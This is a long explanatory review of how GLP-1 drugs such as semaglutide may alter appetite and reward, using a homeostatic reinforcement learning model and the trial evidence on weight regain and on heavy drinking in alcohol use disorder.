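Researchers can't remove receptors from part of a person's brain, so they rely on scans, tests of behavior and what people report. The most useful scan study for separating wanting from liking is by van Bloemendaal and colleagues, which the review *Quieting "Food Noise"* describes. While participants lay in a scanner, a light signaled that chocolate milk was about to arrive through a tube. This let the researchers measure brain activity separately during the wait and during the taste.

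On placebo, reward areas in participants with obesity responded strongly to the light but weakly to the milk itself. On exenatide, the response to the light fell and the response to the taste rose to a more typical level. Participants also ate fewer calories afterward. Blocking the GLP-1 receptor removed these effects, so exenatide seems to have produced them through that receptor.

The review treats the response to the light as wanting and the response to the milk as liking. On that reading, the drug reduced wanting but not liking. But a brain scan doesn't measure either directly, and a weaker response to the light could also result from less hunger, because food cues are more attractive to hungry people. A better test would compare people who had just eaten the same meal, with and without the drug, and offer them both plain and palatable food.

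Another experiment suggests that GLP-1 drugs do not always reduce motivation. *An interoceptive model of energy allostasis linking metabolic and mental health* reports Hanssen and colleagues' finding that liraglutide restored the motivating effect of hunger in people with insulin resistance, whose bodies respond poorly to insulin. The same review describes the human research on GLP-1 drugs and reward as sparse and inconclusive. A systematic review, *Do GLP-1 Receptor Agonists Alter Brain Responses to Reward-Related Cues?*, lists open questions, including whether the changes in brain activity are specific to food and whether they fade, persist or grow during long treatment.

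These experiments did not measure food noise directly. In the scanner, a light comes on and a drink follows, whereas food noise can interrupt someone's work with no food in sight. A weaker response to cues might reduce food noise if the thoughts start with a cue such as smelling a bakery or knowing there is ice cream in the freezer. Less hunger might also reduce it, since hungry people think about food more.

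Paul Ford's evening at the Chinese restaurant is a small hint about which matters more. Someone who was only less hungry would probably want a smaller helping of the usual dish, but Ford wanted the broccoli instead of the chicken, which sounds more like a change in how attractive he found different foods. The reason may be more mundane, though. Fried chicken is heavy, his stomach may have been emptying slowly, and after two weeks on a new drug he may already have learned which foods made him feel unwell.

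## What do the drugs change if reward is the reduction of a bodily deficit?

Experiments on brain regions show where GLP-1 drugs act, but not what they change about hunger. The drugs might reduce eating by making the brain register food that the person has not eaten, by lowering the amount of energy the brain aims for, or by making all food less rewarding. We can state the differences exactly using homeostatic reinforcement learning, a family of models in which an outcome is rewarding to the extent that it reduces drive. Drive is the motivational pressure created by the gap between the body's sensed state and its set point, the value that regulation works to restore.

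### Reward as a fall in drive

Theories of learning usually start from the idea that animals repeat whatever earns them a reward. If a reward is simply whatever animals work for, this explains very little. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, avoided the circle by defining reward in terms of the body. They describe the body's state, H, as a list of regulated quantities such as glucose and temperature. The set point, H*, lists the ideal value of each. Drive, D, measures the distance between the two:

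D(H) = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

Here hᵢ is the current value of one quantity, hᵢ* is its set point, and the exponents n and m determine how steeply drive rises with distance. If a meal changes the state by K, its reward is the drive before it minus the drive after it:

r = D(H) − D(H + K)

In the model, a meal that brings the body closer to its set point produces a positive reward. One that overshoots the set point far enough produces a negative reward, or punishment.

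When n > m > 1, the formula reproduces some familiar facts. Food is worth more to a hungrier animal. Below the set point, a bigger meal is worth more than a small one, though not in proportion to its size. A strong need also lowers the value of things that serve other needs, so a hungry person is less interested in playing chess.

Keramati and Gutkin also proved that if an animal values earlier rewards more than later ones, maximizing this reward keeps its body as close as possible to the set point over time. Without that preference, a later fall in drive would cancel any earlier rise, and the animal could enter dangerous states without losing any reward overall.

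### The brain's estimate of the body

Because the brain has to judge a meal by indirect signals, Keramati and Gutkin replace K in the reward equation with an estimate based on taste and smell, while the body's state still changes by the true amount. They support this with an older experiment in which thirsty animals learned to peck a green key for water. The green key then stopped working, and a yellow key delivered water either to the mouth or directly into the stomach. Only the animals that received it by mouth learned to peck the yellow key, so reward depended on sensing the water in the mouth. But when other animals received some water by each route, they stopped pecking after the same total amount, whatever the mix, so satiation depended on how much water reached the body.

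The brain must also estimate H. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) states that organisms do this through interoception, the sensing of the body's internal condition. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) defines reward as the reduction in deviation that an agent perceives. A drug that changes the estimate could therefore change how rewarding eating is without changing how much energy the body has.

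### One meal, with and without the drug

The following example, which is not from Keramati and Gutkin's paper, applies their model to a GLP-1 drug using invented numbers. Let H be the body's energy on an arbitrary scale, with a set point of 100, and let D = (100 − H)²/100. This is their formula for a single quantity with n = 4 and m = 2, divided by 100 to keep the numbers small.

Someone at H = 60 has a drive of 16. A meal that raises H by 20, to 80, reduces their drive to 4, so the meal's reward is 12.

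Now suppose the drug adds 20 to the sensed value of H. The person is still at 60, but the brain registers 80. The same meal now cuts drive from 4 to 0, so its reward is only 4. The drugs raise the question of wireheading because the injection alone cuts drive from 16 to 4, as much as the meal would have done without the drug.

The basic equation gives the injection a reward of 12. The version with an estimated K gives it almost none, because an injection has no taste or smell to suggest that drive is about to fall. Keramati and Gutkin give the same explanation for why animals don't find intravenous food rewarding. Semaglutide also builds up slowly, so the brain would struggle to connect the relief with the injection. The model therefore gives no reason to expect people to crave their injections, even if they are glad of the effect.

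Two other changes would also reduce this meal's reward from 12 to 4. If the drug lowered the set point to 80, drive would again fall from 4 to 0. If it left H and H* alone but cut the reward of all food to a third, the meal's reward would be a third of 12. The table shows the reward from a 20-unit meal at other levels of H.

| True H before the meal | No drug | Sensed H raised by 20 | Set point lowered to 80 | Food reward cut to a third |
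|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 | 12 | 12 | 6.67 |
| 60 | 12 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 80 | 4 | −4 | −4 | 1.33 |

At H = 80, a false reading or a lower set point makes the meal unpleasant because eating it takes the person past the target, while a general cut in food reward leaves the meal mildly rewarding. At H = 40, a general cut removes more of the reward than the other two changes do. Researchers could distinguish a general cut from the other two by testing people at several levels of hunger, with and without a drug, and measuring how hard they would work for the same meal. The meal's value should fall by a constant amount (8 in this example) if the drug causes a false reading or lowers the set point, and by a constant proportion if it cuts food reward generally.

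### A false reading or a lower set point?

The columns for the false reading and the lower set point are identical, and would be for a meal of any size. The gap is 100 − (H + 20) if the drug adds 20 to sensed H, and 80 − H if it lowers the set point by 20. These are equal, so the two effects could not be distinguished by measuring eating alone.

Even inside the brain, there might be no difference between a false reading of the body's state and a lower set point. *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues, 2021) assumes that an agent senses only the gap between its current state and its ideal one, and knows neither state. For such an agent, a false reading and a lower set point would be the same event.

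If the brain has separate access to H, an experiment could show whether the drug raises sensed H or lowers the set point. Researchers could train rats to press one lever after a day without food and another just after eating, then give the drug to rats that have not eaten. If the drug raises sensed H, the rats should press the "fed" lever. If it lowers the set point, they should press the "unfed" lever but still show little interest in food. Recording from the neurons that carry signals from the gut would also help, since a lower set point should leave those signals unchanged.

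GLP-1 drugs imitate a satiety signal, which suggests that they make the body register a smaller deficit than it has. But in mice they seem to cause weight loss largely through area postrema neurons that have no detectable role in ordinary eating, and activating those neurons may not feel to the animal like having eaten.

### Why weight loss levels off

The same equations can describe body weight if H stands for stored energy and 100 stands for the level at which the person's weight was stable before treatment. They need one addition because, as Laurencon and colleagues point out, H in the original model stays fixed unless the agent acts, so an agent that reached its set point would never need to eat again. Their version lets H drift by itself, as stored energy does in a body that burns it all day.

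Suppose a drug makes the brain register an H of 100 as 120. Eating becomes unrewarding, and H falls as the body uses its stores. When true H reaches 80, the brain registers 100, and the person eats just enough to stay there. Weight loss should therefore slow and stop, and hunger should return to its old level without rising above it. Someone who reached 80 by dieting would continue to feel a drive of 4. This would explain why weight loss usually makes dieters hungrier but doesn't have that effect on people taking semaglutide.

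Weight loss on the drugs slows over time. *Weight Regain After Liraglutide, Semaglutide or Tirzepatide Interruption*, a review of randomized studies, reports figures from STEP 4, a trial in which everyone took semaglutide for 20 weeks before some switched to placebo. Participants lost 10.6% of their weight in the first 20 weeks, and those who stayed on the drug lost a further 7.9% over the next 48. The pace fell from about 0.5% a week to less than 0.2%, even though patients normally start on lower doses.

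A general cut in food reward could also produce a plateau, but only if eating takes money or effort. A third of a positive reward is still positive, so if food were free and effortless, people would stop eating at the same point as before. Suppose the money and effort a meal takes offset 2 units of reward, and people skip the meal when its reward is lower than that. They would skip it when H is above 85 without the drug, above 75 with food reward cut to a third, and above 65 with a false reading of 20. So a plateau is compatible with all three changes. But if the drugs mainly cut food reward, their effect should depend more on how cheap and convenient food is.

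### Regain after stopping

If the drug affects H, H* or food reward only while people take it, those who stop should be below their set point and regain weight. Three trials show that most do. *Weight regain and cardiometabolic effects after withdrawal of semaglutide* followed 327 participants in STEP 1, a 68-week trial of semaglutide, for a year after treatment ended. *Continued Treatment With Tirzepatide for Maintenance of Weight Reduction in Adults With Obesity* (Aronne et al., 2024) reported SURMOUNT-4, which tested tirzepatide using the same design as STEP 4.

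| Trial | Average loss before stopping | After stopping | Those who continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| STEP 1 extension | 17.3% in 68 weeks | Regained 11.6 percentage points in 52 weeks | No such group |
| STEP 4 | 10.6% in 20 weeks | Gained 6.9% in 48 weeks | Lost a further 7.9% |
| SURMOUNT-4 | 20.9% in 36 weeks | Gained 14.0% in 52 weeks | Lost a further 5.5% |

The STEP 1 figures are percentages of starting weight, while the later changes in STEP 4 and SURMOUNT-4 are percentages of weight at the switch. As a share of the weight they had lost, people who stopped the drug regained about two-thirds in STEP 1 and somewhat more than half in the other two trials. STEP 4 and SURMOUNT-4 are better evidence that stopping the drug caused the regain, because participants were randomly assigned to continue or stop. In the STEP 1 extension, the diet and exercise program ended at the same time as the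 drug. The review *GLP1-RA and SGLT2-i* suggests that regain was smaller in STEP 4 partly because the program continued and partly because participants had lost less weight before stopping.

The same review notes that the people who regained most in STEP 1 had lost at least 20% of their weight. The model also predicts this, because in it food is more rewarding the further someone is below the set point. It also predicts that regain should slow as the gap closes. If a third of the loss remains after one year and the gap keeps closing at the same proportional rate, a ninth would remain after two.

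These results are evidence against the idea that a year at a lower weight lowers the body's set point. They may not apply to everyone, because regain in STEP 1 varied widely, averaging 11.6 points with a standard deviation of 7.7. They also don't prove that the brain stores a target weight. Some researchers think weight simply settles where opposing influences, such as appetite, the price of food and the energy a larger body burns, balance. Keramati and Gutkin argue that the two descriptions are mathematically equivalent, because a drive function can always be written with its set point at the balance point.

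### Energy expenditure

People burn less energy after they lose weight, partly because a smaller body needs less. But energy use often falls further than the lost tissue explains. This extra fall, called metabolic adaptation, looks like a defense of the old weight. If a drug lowered the set point for the whole energy system, the body should stop defending the old weight, and metabolic adaptation should shrink or disappear. The same should happen if the drug gave every part of the system a false reading.

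Ravussin and colleagues (2025) tested this in people on a reduced-calorie diet and gave the result in their title, *Tirzepatide did not impact metabolic adaptation in people with obesity, but increased fat oxidation*. The drug apparently changed how much people wanted to eat without making the rest of the body respond as if its stores were full. That is hard to fit into a model with a single H and a single H* for energy. Appetite and energy expenditure probably depend on different readings, and the drug may alter only the one that governs appetite.

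### Meal patterns and tasty food

If injected GLP-1 gives the brain a false reading of a fuller stomach, it should also lengthen the gaps between meals, because rats normally wait longer to eat again when their stomachs are fuller. McGrath, Spreckley and colleagues (2019), in *The homeostatic dynamics of feeding behaviour identify novel mechanisms of anorectic agents*, recorded every bout of eating in rats and estimated how full their stomachs were throughout. GLP-1 changed how long and how fast the rats ate within a bout, but it barely affected the gaps between meals. McGrath and colleagues conclude that GLP-1 and the other substances they tested do not mimic satiety.

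This is weaker evidence about semaglutide than it first appears. The experiment used injections of natural GLP-1, so any false reading of the bodily deficit would have faded long before the next meal was due. Repeating it with a long-acting drug would be a fairer test.

The type of food matters as well. In one part of an experiment described in *GLP-1 receptor agonist exenatide uncouples food intake from hedonic and anticipatory regulation*, exenatide reduced how much monkeys ate of the more palatable food but not of the less palatable one. The worked example can't explain this, because it values food only by its energy. Keramati and Gutkin deal with very tasty food by adding a term, T, that does not depend on need:

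r = D(H) − D(H + K) + T

Suppose someone at the set point considers a dessert with K = 20 and T = 6. Overshooting subtracts 4 from the reward, but the taste adds 6, so the net reward is 2 and the person eats the dessert while full. In the paper's simulations, agents with access to such food settled above the set point, which is one way to describe how obesity might develop.

A drug that cut T to 2 would give the dessert a value of −2, and a false reading of 20 would give it a value of −6. Either would put a full person off dessert. For a hungry person offered plain food, a lower T would leave the meal's value at 12, while the false reading would cut it to 4. The monkeys' behavior looks more like a fall in T.

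Human trials give similar but somewhat inconsistent results. According to the review *GLP‐1 at the Metabolic–Cognitive Interface*, GLP-1 drugs reduce cravings and the preference for energy-dense food without markedly reducing how much people like that food. *Altered eating experience during GLP-1 receptor agonist therapy* reports a similar tendency, but notes that some studies measure momentary craving while others measure preoccupation with food, and that effect sizes vary. Since people on the drugs also report less appetite overall, the drugs may well both lower T and alter the reading of H.

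### Hunger and the willingness to work

Ruth Hanssen and colleagues in Cologne tested more directly how a GLP-1 drug changes the effect of hunger. Their experiment, described in Kretschmer (2022), *Incentive motivation in humans is modulated by GLP-1 and hunger*, included 21 lean people and 16 with obesity. Participants received 0.6 mg of liraglutide, a fifth of the daily dose for obesity, on one evening and a placebo on another. The morning after each dose, before breakfast, they rated their hunger and squeezed a handgrip to win up to €2.40 or a whole cheese roll. The harder they squeezed, relative to their own maximum, the more they could win.

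Lean participants worked harder for rewards when they were hungrier, as the model predicts for food. In participants with obesity, hunger had no detectable effect. Hunger motivated people less when their insulin sensitivity was poor, which helped explain the difference between the groups. After liraglutide, the researchers could no longer detect a difference between people with good and poor sensitivity.

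Reviewers disagree about how the difference disappeared. *An interoceptive model of energy allostasis linking metabolic and mental health* says liraglutide restored hunger's effect in people with insulin resistance, while *Ghrelin and Glucagon-Like Peptide-1* says it blocked that effect in people with good insulin sensitivity. Kretschmer's own summary says the drug both "blunted" the interaction and "normalized" behavior. The study had 37 participants, so its result is too uncertain to rely on heavily.

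The results don't fit the simplest version of the model well under either interpretation. A false reading or a lower set point should make people less hungry, but at any given level of felt hunger, they should value food as much as before. In this experiment, the link between felt hunger and effort itself seemed to change. Hunger also raised effort for money as much as for food, whereas in the model a strong need for food should reduce the value of unrelated rewards. But hungry people may have learned to value money more because it can buy food.

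### Learning from surprises

Participants in the same project also did a task with no food or money at stake, reported in *Liraglutide restores impaired associative learning in individuals with obesity* (Hanssen, Rigoux and colleagues, 2023). They heard a high or low tone and predicted whether a face or a house would appear next. The odds kept changing, so they had to keep revising their expectations. The researchers used a computational model to estimate each person's learning rate, which is how far expectations shift after a surprise.

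On placebo, people with poor insulin sensitivity had a lower learning rate than people with good sensitivity. A single dose of liraglutide raised the learning rate in the poor-sensitivity group and lowered it about half as much in the good-sensitivity group, which brought the two groups close together. Accuracy stayed at about 77% in both groups, so the drug did not make people better at the task. Brain scans showed a matching increase in learning-related activity in the nucleus accumbens of people with poor sensitivity.

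In Keramati and Gutkin's model, a drug that alters hunger changes the reward but not the learning rate. The distinction could matter for how fast habits change. Suppose someone expects a reward of 12 from a meal but gets 4 on the drug. If each meal corrects a tenth of the remaining error, their expectation falls to 4.9 after a week of 21 meals. If each meal corrects only a twentieth, it falls to 6.7. A drug that raised the learning rate would therefore help people learn sooner that a favorite dish has become less rewarding.

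That remains a conjecture, because the participants learned about tones and pictures. Hanssen and colleagues had to discard 40 of 108 sessions, and only 25 people contributed both a drug and a placebo session. Liraglutide also raised insulin levels, so insulin may have caused part of the effect.

### Conflicting signals

The model can explain how animals learn to resist the effects of some drugs. Keramati and Gutkin discuss an experiment in which animals received ethanol, which lowers body temperature, after a distinctive cue. Over eight days, the ethanol lowered their temperature less and less. When the cue came without ethanol, their temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm themselves in advance.

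Ethanol cools the body, so the brain can sense the error and learn to correct it. If a GLP-1 drug alters the brain's reading of the body's energy, that reading contains no error from which people could learn a similar defense against the loss of appetite. Other signals, such as leptin, still reflect the lost fat. A model with one number for energy can't represent a brain in which one signal indicates plenty and another indicates shortage. *An interoceptive model of energy allostasis linking metabolic and mental health* proposes a broader but less formal account, in which the brain combines many signals to predict its energy needs before a deficit appears.

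The single number also leaves out nausea. In the worked example, a person at H = 80 turns down a meal because it would take them past their target. Someone who feels sick might turn down the same meal even though they badly need the energy.

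## Do GLP-1 drugs reduce drinking?

Semaglutide probably reduces heavy drinking in people who have both obesity and alcohol use disorder, at least for the first six months. People with alcohol use disorder struggle to control or stop their drinking despite the harm it does. The best evidence comes from a few small randomized trials, in which many participants could probably tell whether they were getting the drug. Researchers know much less about people of normal weight. In the one trial that included many of them, those on the drug had more heavy drinking days than those on placebo.

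A heavy drinking day is one on which someone drinks more than a set threshold, which differs between trials. Researchers often count these days because many patients want to cut down rather than stop.

### Exenatide

The first trial took place in Copenhagen. Klausen, Jensen and colleagues (2022), in *Exenatide once weekly for alcohol use disorder*, enrolled 127 people seeking treatment who had averaged 17 heavy drinking days in the previous month. The threshold for a heavy drinking day was 60 g of alcohol for men and 48 g for women, or five and four Danish standard drinks. Participants received a weekly injection of 2 mg of exenatide or a placebo for 26 weeks, along with therapy.

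The primary outcome, the measure chosen in advance to judge the treatment, was the change in heavy drinking days. These fell sharply in both groups, with no significant difference between them. But only 58 of the 127 participants completed the trial, and the researchers had designed it to detect a difference of 28 percentage points, or more than eight days a month, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

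Some participants also had brain scans. Exenatide weakened the response to alcohol cues in the ventral striatum, a reward area that includes the nucleus accumbens. However, the researchers found no correlation between this change and how much people drank.

The researchers later divided participants by body mass index (BMI) and found opposite results in people with high and low BMIs. Among the 30 people with obesity, exenatide reduced heavy drinking days by 23.6 percentage points more than placebo did, or about seven days a month. Among the 52 people with a BMI under 25, those on exenatide had 27.5 percentage points more heavy drinking days than those on placebo, or about eight days a month, although their total alcohol intake did not differ. The researchers had not planned this comparison and looked at many other subgroups, so either result could be due to chance.

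A blood test gives the first result some support. The body makes phosphatidylethanol (PEth) only when alcohol is present, so its level in the blood reflects recent drinking without relying on participants' memory or honesty. *Blood phosphatidylethanol measurements indicate GLP‐1 receptor stimulation causes delayed decreases* reports that, among the 30 participants with obesity, PEth levels were lower on exenatide than on placebo at week 26, but not significantly lower at any earlier test.

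### Low-dose semaglutide

Hendershot, Bremmer and colleagues (2025), in *Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults With Alcohol Use Disorder*, studied 48 people who had the disorder but were not trying to drink less. Over nine weeks, each received either a placebo or low weekly doses of semaglutide: 0.25 mg for four weeks, 0.5 mg for the next four, and up to 1 mg in the last week.

The primary outcome was how much people drank in a laboratory. Before treatment and again after eight weeks, the researchers offered participants their favorite drink and paid them if they put off drinking for up to 50 minutes. They could then drink as they liked for two hours. Those on semaglutide drank less and had a lower peak breath alcohol level, and both effects were medium to large.

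Of the 48 participants, 42 stayed until week nine, but this result comes from only 25, mainly because some chose not to drink in the laboratory. Randomization makes the full groups comparable, but not necessarily the subgroups who chose to drink. Semaglutide did not seem to affect that choice, so serious bias is less likely.

In daily life, people on semaglutide craved alcohol less and had fewer drinks on days when they drank. Their heavy drinking days, defined as at least five US drinks for men and four for women, also fell more over time. A US drink contains about 14 g of alcohol, so these thresholds are slightly higher than the Danish ones. They did not drink on fewer days, and their average intake across all days was not significantly lower. The effects on heavy drinking days and drinks per drinking day were small on 0.25 mg and large on 0.5 mg. The higher dose may explain the difference,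 but by then people had also taken the drug for longer.

### Full-dose semaglutide with therapy

The Copenhagen team then ran a trial only in people with obesity. *Once-weekly semaglutide versus placebo in patients with alcohol use disorder* (Klausen, Justesen and colleagues, 2026) enrolled 108 people seeking treatment who had at least six heavy drinking days a month, with heavy drinking defined as before. For 26 weeks, they received either placebo or weekly semaglutide, rising to 2.4 mg if tolerated. Everyone could also have up to ten sessions of cognitive behavioral therapy. In the semaglutide group, 48 of 54 people completed the trial, compared with 40 of 54 on placebo.

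The primary outcome was the change in the percentage of days with heavy drinking. The first two rows and the last row of the table come from the paper, and the others convert its figures into days and relative changes.

| | Semaglutide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy drinking days at the start, out of 30 | 17.1 | 17.2 |
| Fall in percentage points | 41.1 | 26.4 |
| Fall in days, out of 30 | 12.3 | 7.9 |
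| Heavy drinking days left at week 26 | about 5 | about 9 |
| Fall relative to the start | 72% | 46% |
| Change in blood PEth (µmol/L) | −0.24 | 0.00 |

The two falls differ by 14.7 percentage points, but the paper reports a difference of 13.7, from a statistical model that adjusts for each person's heavy drinking days at the start. The groups started almost level, so the adjustment may not fully explain the gap, but the gap makes little practical difference. Over 30 days, 14.7 points is 4.4 days and 13.7 points is 4.1 days (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 6.6).

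These are percentage points, not percentages. NIH's *Adding weekly GLP-1 to cognitive behavioral therapy further reduces heavy drinking* (2026) describes the result as a 41.1% reduction, which understates how much people on semaglutide changed and makes it easy to miss that people on placebo cut their heavy drinking days by nearly half. Most of the improvement in the semaglutide group would probably have happened without the drug.

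People often start drinking less once they have contacted a trial. To allow for this, the researchers counted the heaviest 30 consecutive days of the 40 before each assessment, so the monthly figures reflect slightly heavier drinking than in an ordinary month.

The PEth results are the best evidence that the drug's effect was real, because they don't depend on what people said. People in the placebo group reported drinking 46% less alcohol in total, but their average PEth did not change. They may have exaggerated their progress, or they may have already cut down before giving the first blood sample, which would then have missed their heaviest drinking.

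The effect looks large compared with existing treatments. The FDA has approved three medicines for alcohol use disorder and, according to Axios' *GLP-1 pill could curb heavy drinking, CU Anschutz study finds* (2026), none since 2006. Klausen and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which injected naltrexone, one of the three, prevented about 1.2 heavy drinking days a month. They also counted the people whose drinking fell by at least two of the World Health Organization's four risk levels. One more person achieved this for every 4.3 who took semaglutide instead of placebo, compared with one for every seven or more on existing medicines. But the confidence interval for semaglutide runs from 2.3 to 30, and the medicines were tested on different people. Only a trial that compared semaglutide directly with naltrexone could show which works better.

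### Oral semaglutide

Joseph Schacht and colleagues at the University of Colorado tested semaglutide pills in 50 people seeking treatment for moderate or severe alcohol use disorder. All had a BMI of at least 25, and the men were having at least 28 drinks a week and the women at least 21 (Hedrih, 2026, *Semaglutide might reduce how much people with alcohol use disorder drink*). They took either a placebo or semaglutide, at 3 mg a day for four weeks and then 7 mg a day for another four. All but three completed the eight weeks.

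The trial's primary outcome was alcohol craving in the laboratory. After six weeks, participants held and smelled their favorite drink for three minutes and then rated how much they craved alcohol, according to Psychiatric News Alert's *Oral Semaglutide Shows Promise for Reducing Alcohol Consumption* (2026). The two groups' ratings did not differ significantly, so the trial failed on its primary outcome.

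Several measures of drinking did improve. Of the two key secondary outcomes, semaglutide reduced heavy drinking days but did not significantly reduce average drinks per day, according to AJMC's *Can Oral Semaglutide Reduce Heavy Drinking in Alcohol Use Disorder?* (2026). US trials normally define a heavy drinking day as at least five drinks for men and four for women. epocrates' *Oral semaglutide eases heavy drinking* (2026) reports about 40% fewer heavy drinking days than placebo in the last four weeks, and roughly one drink fewer on each drinking day. It also reports that 81% of people on semaglutide dropped at least one WHO risk level, compared with 54% on placebo.

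Secondary outcomes deserve less weight because each additional test raises the odds of a positive result by chance. If a useless drug has a 5% chance of passing each test, it has about a 10% chance of passing at least one of two independent tests, and about a 40% chance with ten. University of Colorado, Denver's *Clinical Trial of Rybelsus (Semaglutide) Among Adults With Alcohol Use Disorder (AUD)* (2023) shows that the researchers had listed heavy drinking days in advance, so that result is stronger evidence than one for an outcome picked afterwards. The other positive results add less evidence than independent results would, because someone who has fewer drinks each time they drink will usually also have fewer heavy drinking days and a lower risk level.

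The lack of a statistically significant change in average drinks per day does not really contradict the other results. People on semaglutide drank on about as many days as before, so if they had one fewer drink each time, their daily average must have fallen too. The trial was probably too small to distinguish that fall from chance.

The missed primary outcome may reflect the test more than the drug. On a longer craving questionnaire in the same week, people on semaglutide scored significantly lower. In the exenatide trial, by contrast, the brain's response to alcohol cues changed but drinking did not. Reactions to a drink in a laboratory seem a poor guide to how much people drink at home. Still, Schacht's team relied on people's own reports of their drinking and had no blood test to check them, so the result would be weak on its own. It is more convincing because Hendershot and colleagues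 had already found the same pattern, with people drinking less on drinking days but having about as many of those days.

### Pemvidutide

The main results of another trial, RECLAIM, came out in late July 2026, almost at the same time as Schacht's. It tested pemvidutide, Altimmune's experimental drug that activates the receptors for GLP-1 and glucagon. For 24 weeks, 100 people with moderate to severe alcohol use disorder received either 2.4 mg of pemvidutide a week or placebo. Quartr's *Altimmune (ALT) Study result summary* (2026) states that participants had a BMI of at least 25 and that 91% completed the trial. The threshold for a heavy drinking day was five drinks for men and four for women, according to Patsnap Synapse.

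Fierce Biotech reported that heavy drinking days, the primary outcome, fell by 4.2 a week on pemvidutide and 2.75 on placebo. The difference is about six days a month. The drug also increased the number of days without alcohol and sharply reduced PEth. Pharmaphorum's *Altimmune alcohol use disorder drug hits the mark in phase 2* reports that 64.4% of people on the drug dropped two WHO risk levels, compared with 34.8% on placebo. These figures come from the company's announcement, which gives less detail than a full paper. But the trial passed its main test, and its result is similar to that of the second Copenhagen trial, which tested a different drug in another country.

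### Health records and a survey

Studies of health records cover far more people than the trials, and often for longer. But doctors and patients chose who got which drug, so the groups may have differed from the start.

Lähteenvuo, Tiihonen and colleagues (2024), in *Repurposing Semaglutide and Liraglutide for Alcohol Use Disorder*, reduced this problem by comparing periods when the same person was and was not taking a GLP-1 drug. They followed about 228,000 Swedes with alcohol use disorder for a median of more than eight years. The risk of hospitalization for the disorder was 36% lower during semaglutide use and 28% lower during liraglutide use, according to the review *Effects of glucagon-like peptide-1 receptor agonists on alcohol consumption*. This method rules out lasting differences between people, such as their genes or upbringing, but it can't rule out changes that coincide with treatment,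 as when someone starts semaglutide in the same month they resolve to look after their health.

The Swedish study also found that standard alcohol medicines lowered the risk by only 2%. That comparison is probably unfair, because people tend to start those medicines when their drinking is at its worst. The same problem affects a comparison from US records, in which people on semaglutide had a 75% lower risk of another diagnosis of alcohol use disorder than people on naltrexone or topiramate. Doctors prescribe naltrexone for alcohol problems, so the people taking it were probably at higher risk to begin with.

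Comparisons between drugs for the same condition are more informative. In *Associations of semaglutide with incidence and recurrence of alcohol use disorder*, a study of 83,825 Americans with obesity, people on semaglutide had a 50–56% lower risk of a new or repeated diagnosis of alcohol use disorder over a year than people on other obesity drugs. A Danish study described in the review *Glucagon-like Peptide-1 Receptor Agonists* compared about 88,000 people on GLP-1 drugs or DPP-4 inhibitors, which also treat diabetes but hardly affect weight. Those on GLP-1 drugs had fewer alcohol-related events, such as hospital visits for alcohol use disorder.

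*Glucagon-like peptide-1 receptor agonists and risk of substance use disorders* (Cai, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compared GLP-1 drugs with SGLT2 inhibitors, another type of diabetes drug, in US veterans. Among the 524,817 who had no substance use disorder at the start, GLP-1 users were 14–25% less likely to develop one, depending on the substance. According to epocrates, this is roughly one to six fewer cases per 1,000 people over three years. The smaller effect may be more realistic, but it may also understate what semaglutide does, because many of these veterans took older GLP-1 drugs. All these studies rely on medical records, which miss most heavy drinking.

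A survey can detect those smaller changes. Brown University School of Public Health's *Study finds GLP-1 medications may have an unexpected effect on drinking habits* (2026) describes a survey of 2,009 American adults in March and April 2026. Among the 242 who drank alcohol when they started a GLP-1 drug, 44.2% said they drank less in the first three months, 52.6% reported no change and 3.3% said they drank more. In the smaller group who had drunk heavily at least once in the past year, 54.1% said they drank less.

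The survey had no comparison group, and people had to remember how much they used to drink. Someone trying to lose weight has good reason to cut out beer with or without a drug. The placebo group in the second Copenhagen trial shows how much people can report cutting down without the drug, though they were also seeking help to drink less. Expectation may have affected the survey less than the trials, because only 9.7% of respondents had heard that GLP-1 drugs might reduce the urge to drink. The survey is useful mainly because it indicates how common the experience is, and more than half of the drinkers noticed no reduction.

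### Could participants tell which treatment they received?

In a blinded trial, neither the participants nor the staff who assess them know who is getting the drug. This is hard when the drug often causes nausea and weight loss, which can reveal who is taking it. In the second Copenhagen trial, participants wore blindfolds and headphones so that they could not see the syringe or hear the click of the semaglutide pen. But 31 people on semaglutide had nausea, compared with four on placebo, and the semaglutide group lost an average of 11% of their weight, compared with 2% on placebo.

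Some people on placebo evidently did not believe they were getting the drug. Five of the 14 who dropped out left because they had obtained a semaglutide prescription elsewhere. Klausen and colleagues acknowledge the problem but argue that individual results varied enough that many people could not be sure which they were taking. Some participants on placebo lost up to 25 kg, and some on semaglutide lost little or nothing.

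Trial participants may guess which treatment they are receiving even when weight doesn't clearly differ between groups. In Schacht's trial, weight change did not differ significantly, but people on placebo identified their treatment correctly more often than people on semaglutide did.

People who guess that they are on the drug may report less drinking than they really do, which PEth can detect. They may also feel encouraged and actually drink less, while people who guess that they are on placebo may give up. PEth can't separate this from an effect of the drug, because the change in drinking is real. Therapists who notice a patient losing weight might also offer more encouragement.

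In the semaglutide group of the second Copenhagen trial, people who lost more weight also tended to cut their heavy drinking more. The drug could affect both weight and drinking more strongly in some people, or visible weight loss could have given them confidence. Drinking less also cuts calories, but if that were the main reason, the placebo group should have shown the same pattern, and it did not.

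The exenatide trial suggests that people don't drink less merely because they guess they are on the drug. Nausea was more than twice as common on exenatide as on placebo, and 41% of people on exenatide had injection-site reactions, compared with none on placebo. Many could therefore have guessed their treatment, yet the drug showed no overall effect on drinking. But the trial enrolled people between 2017 and 2019, before semaglutide became famous, so participants may have expected less from the drug. A better test would compare a GLP-1 drug with another treatment that causes similar weight loss or nausea.

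### People without obesity, and the trials to come

Only one of the 206 participants in the three semaglutide trials had a BMI below 25. Hendershot and colleagues did not find a clearly better response in people with obesity, but most of their participants without obesity were overweight. In Schacht's trial, heavy drinking fell without weight loss, which gives some reason to think the drug could help thinner people. The main evidence against this comes from the 52 people of normal weight in the exenatide trial. Weight loss would also be more dangerous for people who are already thin.

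It is also unclear what happens after people stop taking the drugs. Klausen and colleagues collected no drinking data after week 26 of the semaglutide trial. In the exenatide trial, 55 people came back six months after treatment. Drinking did not differ between the groups, but those who had taken exenatide scored worse on a questionnaire about alcohol problems.

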